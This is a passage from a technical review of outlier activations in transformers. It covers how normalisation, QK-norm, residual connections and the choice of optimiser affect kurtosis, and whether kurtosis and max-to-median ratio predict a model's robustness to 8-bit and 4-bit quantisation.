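He and colleagues work out one case exactly. Suppose the channels are independent, the values are Gaussian, and every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$. Each value is then a shared part plus a private part, $X_{\alpha,j} = \sqrt{\rho}\,v_j + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_{\alpha,j}$, where $v_j$ and $u_{\alpha,j}$ are standard Gaussians. Averaging the squares over many tokens gives $s_j^2 \approx \rho v_j^2 + 1 - \rho$. Since $v_j^2$ has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 3, the kurtosis is

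$$3\rho^2 + 2\rho(1-\rho) + (1-\rho)^2 = 1 + 2\rho^2.$$

Under the Gaussian formula, kurtosis rises with the similarity between tokens, but only to 3 when all the tokens are identical. For a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives about 2.3. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, layer 2 reached an average input correlation above 0.8 and a kurtosis above 1,000. The vector that the tokens share must therefore be far from Gaussian, with most of its length in one or two channels.

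An outlier channel can also make the tokens similar. If one channel equals 20 on every token and the other 767 are randomly 1 or −1, the expected cosine similarity between two tokens is 400/1,167, or 0.34. Without the large channel, it would be zero. A correlation between the two measurements therefore doesn't establish which caused the other.

Kurtosis and token similarity are strongly correlated in models trained with Adam. In the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layers with the highest kurtosis had the most similar tokens, and both measurements peaked at about the same training steps. The inequality guarantees part of this pattern, since a kurtosis above 1,000 would be impossible with dissimilar tokens. The experiment also shows that Adam-trained models come fairly close to the inequality's limit.

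Experiments that change the architecture are better evidence about causes. He et al. tried several modifications from earlier research on keeping tokens distinct in untrained networks. Making each token attend more to itself reduced kurtosis, and making the activation function more linear usually did too. ReLU was an exception, which shows that calculations for untrained networks can be a poor guide to trained ones. Theory about untrained networks predicts that ReLU makes tokens more similar than the more linear alternatives do, but during training it had the lowest input correlation and lower kurtosis than expected.

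The link between token similarity and kurtosis doesn't hold across optimisers. With SOAP and the rotated version of AdaFactor that resembles Shampoo, tokens were more similar than with AdamW and ordinary AdaFactor, yet kurtosis was much lower. Almost all of the extra similarity appeared as correlations between channels, as in the second row of the table above. Low input correlation is therefore sufficient for low kurtosis when tokens have similar lengths, but it isn't necessary.

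### Simpler normalisation layers do not remove outliers

One explanation for outliers was that normalisation layers learn a scale and an offset for each channel, which could make some channels much larger than others. To test this in models with 130 million parameters, He and colleagues compared LayerNorm with RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean, and Simple RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean either and has no learned parameters.

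Models with each of the three kinds of normalisation developed outliers, and the pre-norm model with Simple RMSNorm had the highest kurtosis. Neither subtracting the mean nor learning a scale for each channel is therefore necessary for outliers to form.

Outliers also appeared with post-norm, the original transformer layout, which normalises the residual stream after adding a block's output. The post-norm model had smaller activations but much higher kurtosis than a model that lacked the usual normalisation layers in every block except the first, so the overall size of the activations doesn't explain the outliers either.

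Hernández-Cano and colleagues use the name "post-normalisation" for a different layout, which is why they seem to disagree when they describe it as free of the tendency to produce outliers. Their models normalise each block's output before adding it to the residual stream, and leave the stream itself unnormalised.

### The Outlier Protected block

Removing normalisation layers from a transformer usually makes it train more slowly or fail. The Outlier Protected (OP) block makes up for their absence in other ways:

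$$\hat{\mathbf{X}} = \mathbf{X} + \beta_1\,\mathrm{Attention}(\mathbf{X}), \qquad \mathbf{X}_{\text{out}} = \hat{\mathbf{X}} + \beta_2\,\mathrm{FeedForward}(\alpha\hat{\mathbf{X}}).$$

The factors $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are smaller than 1 and typically proportional to one over the square root of the number of layers. With pre-norm, the residual stream grows from layer to layer while the inputs to each block stay the same size, so each successive block changes the stream by a smaller proportion. The factors replace this side effect. The optional factor $\alpha$ keeps the values entering the activation function at a reasonable size.

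The OP block also normalises the query and key vectors inside attention, a step called QK-norm. Attention scores are inner products of queries and keys. In a pre-norm model, the normalisation layer indirectly limits the size of these scores. Without any limit, they can grow until each token attends to only one other token, which makes training unstable.

He and colleagues tested how much this matters in models with 320 million parameters. A model without normalisation layers or QK-norm reached a perplexity of 17.4 at a low learning rate. At the usual rate it reached 16.6, but only with an attention implementation that is more numerically stable than the basic one. The OP model reached 16.2, the same as a standard pre-norm model. (Adding QK-norm to the pre-norm model gave 16.0, slightly better than either.)

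The two designs also performed about equally well at other sizes:

| Parameters | Pre-norm perplexity | OP perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 100M | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320M | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2B | 13.9 | 13.9 |

He and colleagues describe the OP model's kurtosis at 1.2 billion parameters as up to four orders of magnitude lower, which again makes sense only for kurtosis minus 1, though the difference is large with or without the subtraction. At 7 billion parameters, the OP model's average kurtosis peaked below 10, compared with over 600 for the pre-norm model, and the two had similar training losses.

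The OP block doesn't eliminate outliers. Its kurtosis rises slowly during training, along with input correlation, and in the final layers its kurtosis is often similar to that of a pre-norm model. He et al. suggest that the task itself may cause some of this, because the last layer has to arrange its activations so that the next token is easy to predict.

When Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained OP models with 8-bit attention, the learned scales in QK-norm grew out of control and the loss diverged. Keeping the scales fixed only delayed the divergence, but the researchers prevented it by also normalising each block's output.

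### Which change reduces kurtosis?

The OP block differs from pre-norm in several ways, so He and colleagues also trained models with only some of the changes. The models had 130 million parameters and used AdamW. The table gives the peak kurtosis of the input to the second block, as a mean and standard deviation over three random seeds, and the peak root-mean-square input correlation. "Scaled" means the model multiplies the output of each block by a factor below 1.

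| Scaled | QK-norm | Inputs with their own normalisation layer | Input correlation | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | All (standard pre-norm) | 0.72 | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
| Yes | No | All | 0.47 | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| Yes | Yes | All | 0.24 | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Queries, keys and values | 0.29 | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Values | 0.27 | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Queries and keys | 0.15 | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
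| Yes | No | Queries and keys | 0.37 | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
| Yes | Yes | None (OP) | 0.17 | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Most of the reduction in peak kurtosis came from changes that kept every normalisation layer. Scaling the blocks' outputs and adding QK-norm reduced it about tenfold, from 131.8 to 12.7. Removing all the pre-norm layers then reduced it about threefold, to 4.3. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 10.2, that second difference is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

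QK-norm seems especially important. The three models without it have the highest kurtosis values in the table, and adding it to the model that normalises just the inputs to queries and keys reduced kurtosis from 64.0 to 2.5. It may work by keeping tokens distinct. If every token in a sequence attends only to the first token, attention adds the same vector to all of them, which makes them more similar. QK-norm makes such extreme attention harder to produce by limiting the attention scores.

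He and colleagues point out that the blocks in the two best designs are also homogeneous, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output. Normalising the input to the values or the feed-forward block removes this property, because the block's output then stays the same size however large the residual stream becomes. The design that normalises the values' input had a large early rise in kurtosis, as pre-norm models do, although the peak was only 6.4. However, the model with a kurtosis of 64.0 is also homogeneous, so homogeneity alone does not prevent outliers.

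Across the eight designs, models with more similar tokens nearly always had higher peak kurtosis. In all eight, peak kurtosis was below the limit given by the identity, which is about 398 for the pre-norm model and 22 for the OP model.

Scaling block outputs also works in larger models. In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, initialising $\beta$ at 0.1 and training it with the other parameters reduced peak kurtosis by about a factor of ten and raised perplexity by 0.2. Peak kurtosis was still higher than in the OP model.

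### Is normalisation to blame?

Elhage et al. concluded that normalisation layers were not responsible for outliers, and suspected Adam instead. He et al. concluded that normalisation layers do matter. They disagree partly because their experiments changed different things. Elhage et al. removed the learned parameters but kept the normalisation. He et al. got the same result when they did this, and saw a large reduction in outliers only when they removed the normalisation step itself. Both groups agree that Adam contributes.

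The comparison between OP and pre-norm models is weak evidence against normalisation, since scaling and QK-norm could explain most of the difference. Two smaller experiments are more convincing. In the first, He and colleagues added a single LayerNorm to an OP model, just before the final prediction. Kurtosis and input correlation rose in the last few blocks before the new layer but barely changed in earlier blocks, and perplexity got worse by 0.1. In the second, the image-classifier experiment described earlier, the versions with normalisation layers had higher kurtosis under both Adam and SGD.

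Normalisation layers probably encourage outliers, but their effect depends on the rest of the model. A pre-norm model trained with SOAP can have low kurtosis, and QK-norm and scaled outputs also reduce kurtosis sharply in a model that keeps all its normalisation layers. He et al. attribute the extreme outliers in large language models to the combination of pre-norm layers and diagonal optimisers.

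### Residual connections preserve outliers

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* that residual connections also contribute to outlier features. Their analysis uses excess kurtosis.

Without a residual connection, each output channel is a weighted sum of the values the layer computes, $y = \sum_i a_i u_i$. If the $u_i$ are independent with equal variance and the same excess kurtosis $\gamma$, and the squared weights add up to 1, then

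$$\gamma_y = \gamma\sum_i a_i^4.$$

When all the weights have magnitude $1/\sqrt{d}$, the sum is $1/d$. At a width of 768, mixing the channels this way would reduce an excess kurtosis of 100 to 0.13. This is a version of the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent values tend towards a Gaussian. The reduction requires the weights to be spread out. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, excess kurtosis doesn't fall.

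With a residual connection, the output also contains the old value of the same channel, $y_j = x_j + \sum_i W_{ij}\phi(x_i)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function. Ji and colleagues derive the excess kurtosis of $y_j$ for random Gaussian weights. When the width is large, their formula simplifies to

$$\gamma_y \approx \frac{\gamma}{(1+m_2)^2},$$

where $m_2$ is the mean square of $\phi(x)$. For ReLU, $m_2$ is 0.5, so an excess kurtosis of 100 falls to about 44 instead of 0.13. The residual connection carries most of the outlier forward.

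Ji and colleagues write that residual connections can amplify heavy tails as well as preserve them, but in this formula they only slow the decline in kurtosis. For kurtosis to grow, blocks must keep adding to values that are already large, which can't happen if the weights are independent of the activations, as the analysis assumes. The analysis also gives every channel the same distribution, so it describes occasional extreme values better than channels that are always larger than the others.

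This explanation fits the results on scaling. Multiplying a block's output by a small $\beta$ makes the residual connection more dominant, but that connection only preserves what is already in the stream, which starts with few outliers. If the blocks introduce outliers during training, shrinking their outputs reduces how much those outliers build up in the stream.

### Training without residual connections

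To test the theory, Ji and colleagues trained models with 194 million parameters and 24 layers on about 13 billion tokens. The models without residual connections needed a special recipe. It used KL Shampoo, a variant of the Shampoo optimiser, and orthogonal starting weights, which preserve the lengths of vectors. It also reduced attention scores progressively in deeper layers. The table shows excess kurtosis at the end of training, averaged over layers:

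| Residual connections | Optimiser | Starting weights | Attention scores reduced with depth | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | AdamW | Default | No | 23,142 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Default | No | 186 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | No | 114 |
| Yes | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 115 |
| No | KL Shampoo | Orthogonal | Yes | 0.01 |

The last two rows differ only in the residual connections, and removing them reduced excess kurtosis from 115 to almost exactly the Gaussian value. The model without them still had an RMSNorm layer before each block, so such layers do not inevitably produce outliers. Switching the optimiser from AdamW to KL Shampoo, with the residual connections kept, reduced excess kurtosis by a factor of 124.

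These are single training runs, but the gap in the last two rows is far larger than the seed variation in He and colleagues' experiments. However, the figures can't be compared directly with theirs. A value of 23,142 is possible at this width only if the calculation pooled values from many tokens, so a few massive activations could account for much of the total.

The model trained with AdamW and without residual connections barely learned, so we can't learn much from it about how removing them affects outlier features. Its training loss was 6.48 after 20,000 steps, compared with about 2.67 for the full recipe. Ji and colleagues suggest that optimisers like Adam quickly destroy the even mixing that orthogonal weights provide. In a simplified calculation, one step in which every weight moves by $\eta$ can push an orthogonal matrix away from orthogonality by about $\eta\sqrt{d} + \eta^2 d$.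 A step that treats all singular directions equally, as Muon's roughly does, pushes it away by only about $\eta$. Activations in models without residual connections also stayed nearly Gaussian with Muon and SOAP.

Some of the architectural fixes don't combine well. QK-norm helps the OP block, but when Ji and colleagues replaced their own attention scaling with it, the loss stalled near 7.4.

Removing residual connections also made the models somewhat worse at full precision. Models trained with KL Shampoo averaged 43.5% accuracy on eight benchmarks without residual connections and 45.2% with them. In models with 730 million parameters, the gap was wider, at 2.7 percentage points. The OP block did not cause a comparable loss in He and colleagues' experiments, although they measured perplexity rather than benchmark accuracy.

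A less drastic option is to let each layer read a learned mixture of earlier layers' outputs, a design called attention residuals. Ji and colleagues calculate that an even mixture of $m$ independent outputs would divide excess kurtosis by $m$, a much smaller reduction than the factor of $d$ from mixing channels. They measured three public models with about 0.6 billion parameters, with mixed results. At the input to attention in layer 3, excess kurtosis was 192 in the standard model and 1.3 in the one with full attention residuals. In layer 26, it was 2.3 in the standard model and 50 in the other. The models had also trained on sequences of different lengths, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design.

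### Softmax and linear attention

Standard attention uses the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. An attention head therefore can't give a token zero weight, and it needs large differences between scores to get close to zero. For example, a token must score 11.5 higher than 1,000 others with equal scores to receive 99% of the weight. Dong and colleagues see this as a source of outliers. During training, the largest score in their softmax model rose from about 4 to 10 while attention became more concentrated.

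Linear attention avoids the softmax, but the evidence that it reduces outliers is mixed. Dong and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B, which uses softmax, with a 1.3-billion-parameter model that uses gated linear attention. The clearest difference was in the weights, whose excess kurtosis rose above 2 in Qwen3 but levelled off near 1.1 in the linear-attention model. Activation kurtosis spiked in both models during training and did not differ as clearly between them.

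The linear-attention model also had its own source of outliers. It keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, and a learned gate controls how much of that memory is retained. The gate needs an extremely negative input, around −120, to erase the memory almost completely, and a positive input to keep it. The largest values in this part of the model reached about 350. They occur inside the attention block, so measuring only the residual stream could miss them.

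The two models differ in more than their attention. Many current models, including Qwen3, use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU, which multiplies two projections of the same input. When the weights of the two projections point in similar directions, the output grows roughly with the square of the input. Dong and colleagues found that this alignment was stronger in Qwen3. Because SwiGLU can produce outliers by itself, He and colleagues avoided it in their largest experiments. A fair test of attention type would compare two models with the same feed-forward blocks, size, data and optimiser.

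## Do lower values predict that a model will survive low-precision arithmetic?

Low kurtosis is a fairly good sign that a model will survive 8-bit arithmetic. At 4 bits, neither kurtosis nor the max-to-median ratio (MMR) reliably predicts survival. In the broadest comparison of optimisers so far, the optimiser that produced the highest MMR also produced the most robust models at every size above 125 million parameters.

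Most of the tests below use post-training quantisation, which rounds the numbers in a finished model without training it any further.

### Fifteen models at 8 bits

The best evidence for kurtosis comes from 125-million-parameter models in three designs, which He and colleagues trained with five sets of training settings. They trained the models on about 12 billion tokens, then rounded the weights and activations to 8-bit integers. The table lists the models in order of kurtosis. As before, the AdamW settings are cumulative, starting with the default, then removing dropout, raising the learning rate and increasing ε.

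| Kurtosis | Design | Training setting | Perplexity, full precision | Perplexity, 8-bit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | OP | SOAP | 14.71 | 14.87 | 1% |
| 3.6 | OP | Default | 15.64 | 16.01 | 2% |
| 4.5 | Gated | Default | 15.63 | 16.2 | 4% |
| 5.1 | Standard | SOAP | 14.80 | 16.43 | 11% |
| 6.0 | OP | Larger ε | 14.89 | 15.62 | 5% |
| 7.1 | OP | No dropout | 15.15 | 15.78 | 4% |
| 12.0 | OP | Higher learning rate | 14.96 | 15.60 | 4% |
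| 16.0 | Gated | Larger ε | 14.78 | 15.54 | 5% |
| 16.7 | Gated | SOAP | 14.65 | 15.64 | 7% |
| 25.6 | Standard | Default | 16.00 | 63.4 ± 50.1 | 296% |
| 28.8 | Gated | No dropout | 15.08 | 18.7 | 24% |
| 28.8 | Gated | Higher learning rate | 14.99 | 17.04 | 14% |
| 43.6 | Standard | Larger ε | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 | 1,323% |
| 46.7 | Standard | No dropout | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 | 582% |
| 61.4 | Standard | Higher learning rate | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 | 283% |

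The rank correlation between kurtosis and the increase in perplexity is 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Perplexity rose by 11% or less in all nine models with a kurtosis below 17, and by more than 11% in all six with a kurtosis above 25.

The rank correlation is still about 0.8 among the eleven models that survived, so kurtosis also reflects differences in mild damage. But among the four standard models trained with AdamW, which all failed, the correlation is −0.4. The one with a kurtosis of 61.4 had a perplexity of 59.0 after rounding, while the one with a kurtosis of 43.6 reached 216.2. The ± values come from three random samples of the text used to set the rounding ranges. The difference in perplexity is about three standard errors, so the choice of text probably doesn't explain it, but variation between training runs might, since the ± values don't cover it.

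A model's design also matters at a given kurtosis. Perplexity nearly quadrupled in the standard model, with a kurtosis of 25.6, but rose by at most 24% in the gated models at 28.8. One possible reason is that these values are averages over layers, while a single badly rounded layer can ruin a model's output. Kaliaperumal found that keeping a few vulnerable operations in 16-bit precision raised a BERT model's accuracy from 54.33% to 89.42%, almost its original level, so a few operations can cause most of the damage.

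*Quantizable Transformers*, the source of He and colleagues' rounding recipe, reports a similar pattern in BERT. Its experiments modified the softmax in attention so that attention weights could be exactly zero. The strongest version reduced average kurtosis from 3,076 to 80 and 8-bit perplexity from 1,294 to 4.55, close to the full-precision value of 4.41. Weaker versions left kurtosis between about 1,700 and 2,500, and all of those models failed at 8 bits. As in the OPT models, kurtosis didn't predict which failures were worst. Perplexity was 1,469 at a kurtosis of 1,707 but 451 at 2,159.

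### Six optimisers at 4 bits

Vlassis and colleagues tested whether the metrics still work when models are trained with different optimisers. They trained one architecture with six optimisers and compared the models at the same validation loss. They then rounded the weights and inputs of every linear layer to 4 bits, with a separate scale for each token and each row of weights.

The table gives the rounded models' average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, where random guessing would score about 33%. Only three of the optimisers were used to train models at 1.5 billion parameters.

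| Optimiser | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 45.15 | 49.23 | 59.22 | 62.51 |
| Muon | 45.23 | 47.42 | 50.00 | 47.75 |
| PSGD | 47.39 | 50.09 | 52.11 | – |
| Scion | 46.04 | 49.80 | 53.74 | – |
| Shampoo | 45.68 | 53.93 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
| SOAP | 46.35 | 49.08 | 46.22 | – |

Muon had the lowest MMR in the learning-rate experiments and Shampoo the highest, so choosing by MMR would have meant picking Muon. But at 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon model scored 47.75% after rounding and the Shampoo model scored 63.88%. The best full-precision models trained with AdamW, Muon and Shampoo at that size were within 1.3 points of each other, so the 16-point gap probably did not exist before rounding.

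Vlassis and colleagues plotted accuracy against MMR and kurtosis for the 760-million-parameter models and found little or no correlation with either. Each plot has six points, one per optimiser, so even a correlation of 0.8 would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a moderate relationship could easily go undetected. The contrast between Muon and Shampoo is harder to dismiss, because it is the opposite of what the metrics would predict and appears at all four sizes from 350 million parameters upwards.

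SOAP's results also weaken the case for kurtosis as a predictor. SOAP gave He and colleagues their best 8-bit model, but at 760 million parameters it had the lowest 4-bit accuracy of the six optimisers. At 125 million parameters, the size He and colleagues used, it beat AdamW at 4 bits, but only by about a point.

The ranking also depends on how one measures the damage. At 500 million parameters, Shampoo had both the highest accuracy after rounding and the highest test loss.

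### How rounding errors grow from layer to layer

Vlassis and colleagues explain the failure of MMR by following the rounding error through the network. They treat the network as a chain of modules, where module $\ell$ computes $\mathbf{h}_\ell = f_\ell(\mathbf{h}_{\ell-1})$. In the quantised network, both the module and its input are slightly wrong, so the output becomes $\mathbf{h}^q_\ell = f^q_\ell(\mathbf{h}^q_{\ell-1})$. The difference splits exactly into two parts:

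$$\mathbf{h}^q_\ell - \mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{a}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell.$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_\ell$ is the inherited error, caused by the wrong input, and $\mathbf{b}_\ell$ is the new error, caused by rounding in this module.

Suppose a module should multiply 10 by 3, but earlier errors have turned the 10 into 10.2 and rounding has turned the 3 into 3.1. The output is 31.62 instead of 30. The wrong input adds 0.60 to the output if the multiplier is 3, and 0.62 if it is 3.1. Vlassis and colleagues average the two, so the inherited error is 0.61. The same calculation for the rounded multiplier gives a new error of 1.01, and the two add up to the total error of 1.62.

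To compare modules, they divide the squared length of the error by the squared length of the correct output. This relative error, $R_\ell$, has three terms:

$$R_\ell = \underbrace{\frac{\lVert\mathbf{a}_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_\ell\rVert^2}}_{A_\ell\text{: inherited}} + \underbrace{\frac{\lVert\mathbf{b}_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_\ell\rVert^2}}_{B_\ell\text{: new}} + \underbrace{\frac{2\langle\mathbf{a}_\ell,\mathbf{b}_\ell\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_\ell\rVert^2}}_{C_\ell\text{: interaction}}.$$

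The interaction term is positive when the inherited and new errors point in similar directions and negative when they partly cancel. The gain, $G_\ell = A_\ell/R_{\ell-1}$, measures how much a module amplifies the relative error it receives.

Small differences in gain compound over many modules. If we ignore the interaction term, a hypothetical network of 50 modules, each with a new error of 0.001 and a gain of 1, has a final relative error of 0.05. Under the same assumption, halving the new error but raising the gain to 1.1 gives a final error of about 0.58. Fewer outliers would reduce the new error in each module, but in this example the 10% higher gain far outweighs that benefit.

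For a linear layer with weights $\mathbf{W}$, the gain compares how much the layer stretches the incoming error $\mathbf{e}$ with how much it stretches the correct input:

$$G_\ell \approx \left(\frac{\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{e}\rVert/\lVert\mathbf{e}\rVert}{\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h}\rVert/\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert}\right)^2.$$

(The exact version adds half of the weights' rounding error to $\mathbf{W}$ in the numerator.) A layer that stretches the correct input more than the error has a gain below 1, so it reduces the relative error. In the 760-million-parameter models, Muon had the highest gain in linear layers and AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest, which matches their accuracy after rounding. Muon's evenly spread updates may explain its high gain, because a matrix with equal singular values stretches every vector by the same factor and so can't stretch the correct input more than the error.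 Vlassis and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They also found that the inherited term was much larger than the other two in nearly every module. But they counted normalisation layers, residual connections and activation functions as separate modules and rounded only the linear layers, so many modules could not add any new error. All inherited error also started as new error in an earlier module. The differences in gain between optimisers are therefore better evidence that amplification matters.

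The relative error at the end of the network correlated strongly with accuracy, but measuring it requires running the quantised model, at which point one could measure accuracy directly. The decomposition is more useful for finding out why a model failed than for predicting whether it will fail.

### Even one layer depends on more than outliers

Kurtosis is an incomplete guide even to the new error in a single layer. Federici, van Breugel and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Quantization Error*, derive an approximate signal-to-noise ratio for a linear layer after rounding its inputs to $b$ bits:

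$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx 12\,(2^b-1)^2 \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}[r(\mathbf{x})^2]}}_{\text{concentration}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}{\lVert\mathbf{W}\rVert_F^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2}}_{\text{alignment}}.$$

For the symmetric rounding used so far, the range $r(\mathbf{x})$ is twice the largest absolute value in $\mathbf{x}$, and $\lVert\mathbf{W}\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Each extra bit multiplies the ratio by about 4, and going from 8 bits to 4 reduces it by a factor of about 290.

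A large outlier lowers the concentration term because it increases the range much more than it increases the typical value. Federici and colleagues note that this term is closely related to kurtosis. Alignment measures whether the weights respond strongly to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Rotating the activations and weights together can remove nearly all the outliers, but it doesn't change alignment.

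In many of the layers that Federici and colleagues examined, alignment was more than 10 decibels below the best achievable value. This gap is equivalent to losing 1.7 bits, and it would not show up in any outlier metric.

Rounding the weights and rounding the activations both add noise, and the noisier of the two largely determines the result. In the Llama layers examined, the activations were usually noisier, so reducing activation outliers should help. It would do little in a model where most of the noise comes from rounding the weights.

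### Weight kurtosis can fall while the damage grows

*When Flat Minima Fail* tested all 154 public checkpoints of Pythia-160m by rounding only the weights, in groups of 128 with their own scales, and leaving the activations at full precision. Late in training, the damage from 4-bit rounding grew enormously:

| Training step | Full-precision perplexity | Increase at 8 bits | Increase at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
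| 70,000 | 33.7 | 0.11% | 11.4% |
| 100,000 | 34.0 | 0.20% | 47.0% |
| 120,000 | 34.9 | 0.56% | 158.4% |
| 143,000 | 35.3 | 0.79% | 517.1% |

Meanwhile, the excess kurtosis of the weights fell from its peak of 27.9 to 3.3. The correlation between weight kurtosis and 4-bit damage during this phase was −0.26, which is hard to distinguish from zero because it is based on only some of the 16 checkpoints where the study measured kurtosis. Still, a growing number of extreme weights can't explain the collapse if the weights were becoming less extreme.

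The result is much weaker evidence about activation outliers, because weight kurtosis is a different quantity. Activation outliers could even have contributed, since the layer multiplies each weight's rounding error by the corresponding activation, so a huge activation magnifies the error. McClendon and colleagues found that in a larger Pythia model, three channels came to hold nearly all of one token's energy late in training. The 160-million-parameter model may have changed similarly, but the study didn't measure its activations.

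The study suggests instead that weights drifted to positions that fit the 4-bit grid badly, but acknowledges that it can't explain why. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the learning rate affected robustness and that averaging several checkpoints made models more robust. Outlier metrics don't measure either effect.

Weight kurtosis can also mean different things in different parts of a model. *Adaptive Layer-Wise Transformations for Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025) chose between two ways of transforming each layer of LLaMA-2-7B before rounding it. In attention layers, high weight kurtosis was usually paired with an affine transformation and low kurtosis with a rotation, while in feed-forward layers the pattern was reversed.

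The fine-tuning study by Sander and colleagues provides almost no evidence for either side. They described activation kurtosis as an imperfect predictor of 4-bit accuracy, but both sets of models turned out to have used AdamW. In their correction notice, they add that repeating the rounding could change accuracy by several points, more than most of the differences they reported. Activation kurtosis differed by less than 2% between the two sets on every benchmark. The set with lower kurtosis lost less accuracy on only three of the eight benchmarks, but the study rounded only the weights, so there was little reason to expect a close relationship.

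### Can the 8-bit and 4-bit results both be right?

Bit width probably explains much of the apparent conflict. Rounding a token with 1,920 Gaussian channels, the width of the 760-million-parameter models, to 8 bits adds a squared error of about 0.007% of the token's squared length. Rounding it to 4 bits adds about 2%, even though the token has no outliers. At 8 bits, a model without outliers therefore has almost no error to amplify, and only severe outliers cause much damage. At 4 bits, every layer adds a substantial error, so the gain becomes important.

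The sizes of the losses fit this explanation. Perplexity rose by about 30% in the least damaged model in the Vlassis experiment, more than in any of the eleven models that survived 8-bit rounding in He and colleagues' table. But He and colleagues didn't test 4 bits, and Vlassis and colleagues didn't test 8-bit post-training quantisation, so neither group checked whether kurtosis stops predicting damage when the same models go from 8 bits to 4.

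Outliers still matter at 4 bits. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) trained 1-billion-parameter models with simulated rounding, with and without a penalty on kurtosis. The penalty made a difference of less than 1% with full-precision weights, 3 to 4% with 4-bit weights and 21% with 3-bit weights. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned image models with S2D, their penalty on large singular values, and improved accuracy at 4 bits by up to 7%. S2D changes both the size of the outliers and how much layers amplify errors, so the kurtosis penalty is the cleaner test of outliers alone.

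Whether lower kurtosis predicts less damage seems to depend on what else varies between the models. Adding a kurtosis penalty to an otherwise identical training recipe mainly changes the outliers, and lower kurtosis then goes with less damage. Changing the optimiser also affects the gain, which can outweigh any benefit from having fewer outliers. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training combines the Muon optimiser with changes to normalisation and the embeddings. According to Xu, its 1.4-billion-parameter model did much better at 4 bits than a comparison model trained with Adam, but it is unclear how much the optimiser contributed.

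The rounding scheme matters at least as much as kurtosis in some experiments. He and colleagues fixed their activation ranges in advance, so a massive activation on one token could reduce the precision of every other token, which the separate scales in the Vlassis experiment prevent. Kaliaperumal's 8-bit experiments on one BERT model, with a peak kurtosis of 271 throughout, show how much the scheme can change:

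| How the study rounded the activations | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One scale for all channels | 54.33% |
| Two groups of channels | 49.46% |
| Three groups | 66.12% |
| Four groups | 86.18% |
| Full precision | 89.66% |

These results come from one training run, but kurtosis didn't change, so it can't explain the large jump from three groups to four.

Many current 4-bit methods transform the activations before rounding. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that the error depends on the ratio of extreme to typical values within each group that shares a scale. A random rotation greatly reduces this ratio by spreading an outlier over all the channels. Using small groups also limits how many values an outlier affects. In the NVFP4 format, each scale covers 16 values, so one outlier among 4,096 channels reduces the precision of just 15 others. High kurtosis across a whole layer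 is therefore a poor reason to expect failure when a method uses rotation or small groups.

Muon's collapse also depended on the rounding method. When Vlassis and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with simulated 4-bit rounding and a rotation, Muon reached 67.08%, almost the same as Shampoo's 67.34%. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) rounded only the weights of small language models to 4 bits, and models trained with Muon and its variants had the lowest perplexity afterwards. Muon's weakness may therefore be specific to rounding activations without rotating them first.

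The choice of where to measure outliers could also explain part of the disagreement. The correlation plots from Vlassis and colleagues used only the output of the last block, which a problem in a middle layer would not necessarily affect. Their models trained with Shampoo had a large spike in rounding error at one intermediate layer, which they handled by excluding the top 1% of values when they plotted the decomposition. Measuring MMR at the input to every rounded layer would be a fairer test, although it still wouldn't capture the gain.

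A narrow range of kurtosis values doesn't explain the exceptions well, although it can make a real relationship hard to detect. Among He and colleagues' four failed models, kurtosis ranged from 25.6 to 61.4, and the model with the highest value had the smallest increase in perplexity. Vlassis and colleagues reported substantial differences in MMR between optimisers at 4 bits, so a narrow range is unlikely to explain why MMR failed as a predictor there.

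A model can also do well on one measure of survival and badly on another. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) cites earlier findings that perplexity and standard benchmarks understate the harm to tasks that rely on stored knowledge or on examples in the prompt. Its own tests link this understatement to the ratio of extreme to typical values in a layer's input. A small rise in perplexity, like the 1% for the OP model trained with SOAP, is therefore good evidence that the model still predicts text well, but weaker evidence that it has kept all its abilities.

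## Does high kurtosis mean that individual channels carry distinct information?

No. Per-token kurtosis far above 3 is good evidence that the axes of the residual stream differ from random directions. It doesn't show that people can interpret any channel, or that the model's concepts align with channels. A rotation can reduce kurtosis from several hundred to 3 without changing what the model computes, and some of the largest channels are nearly constant.

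### Kurtosis as a test for a privileged basis

A coordinate system is a privileged basis if its axes behave differently from random directions. Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream not to have one, because a transformer's design gives no channel a role that a mixture of channels couldn't have.
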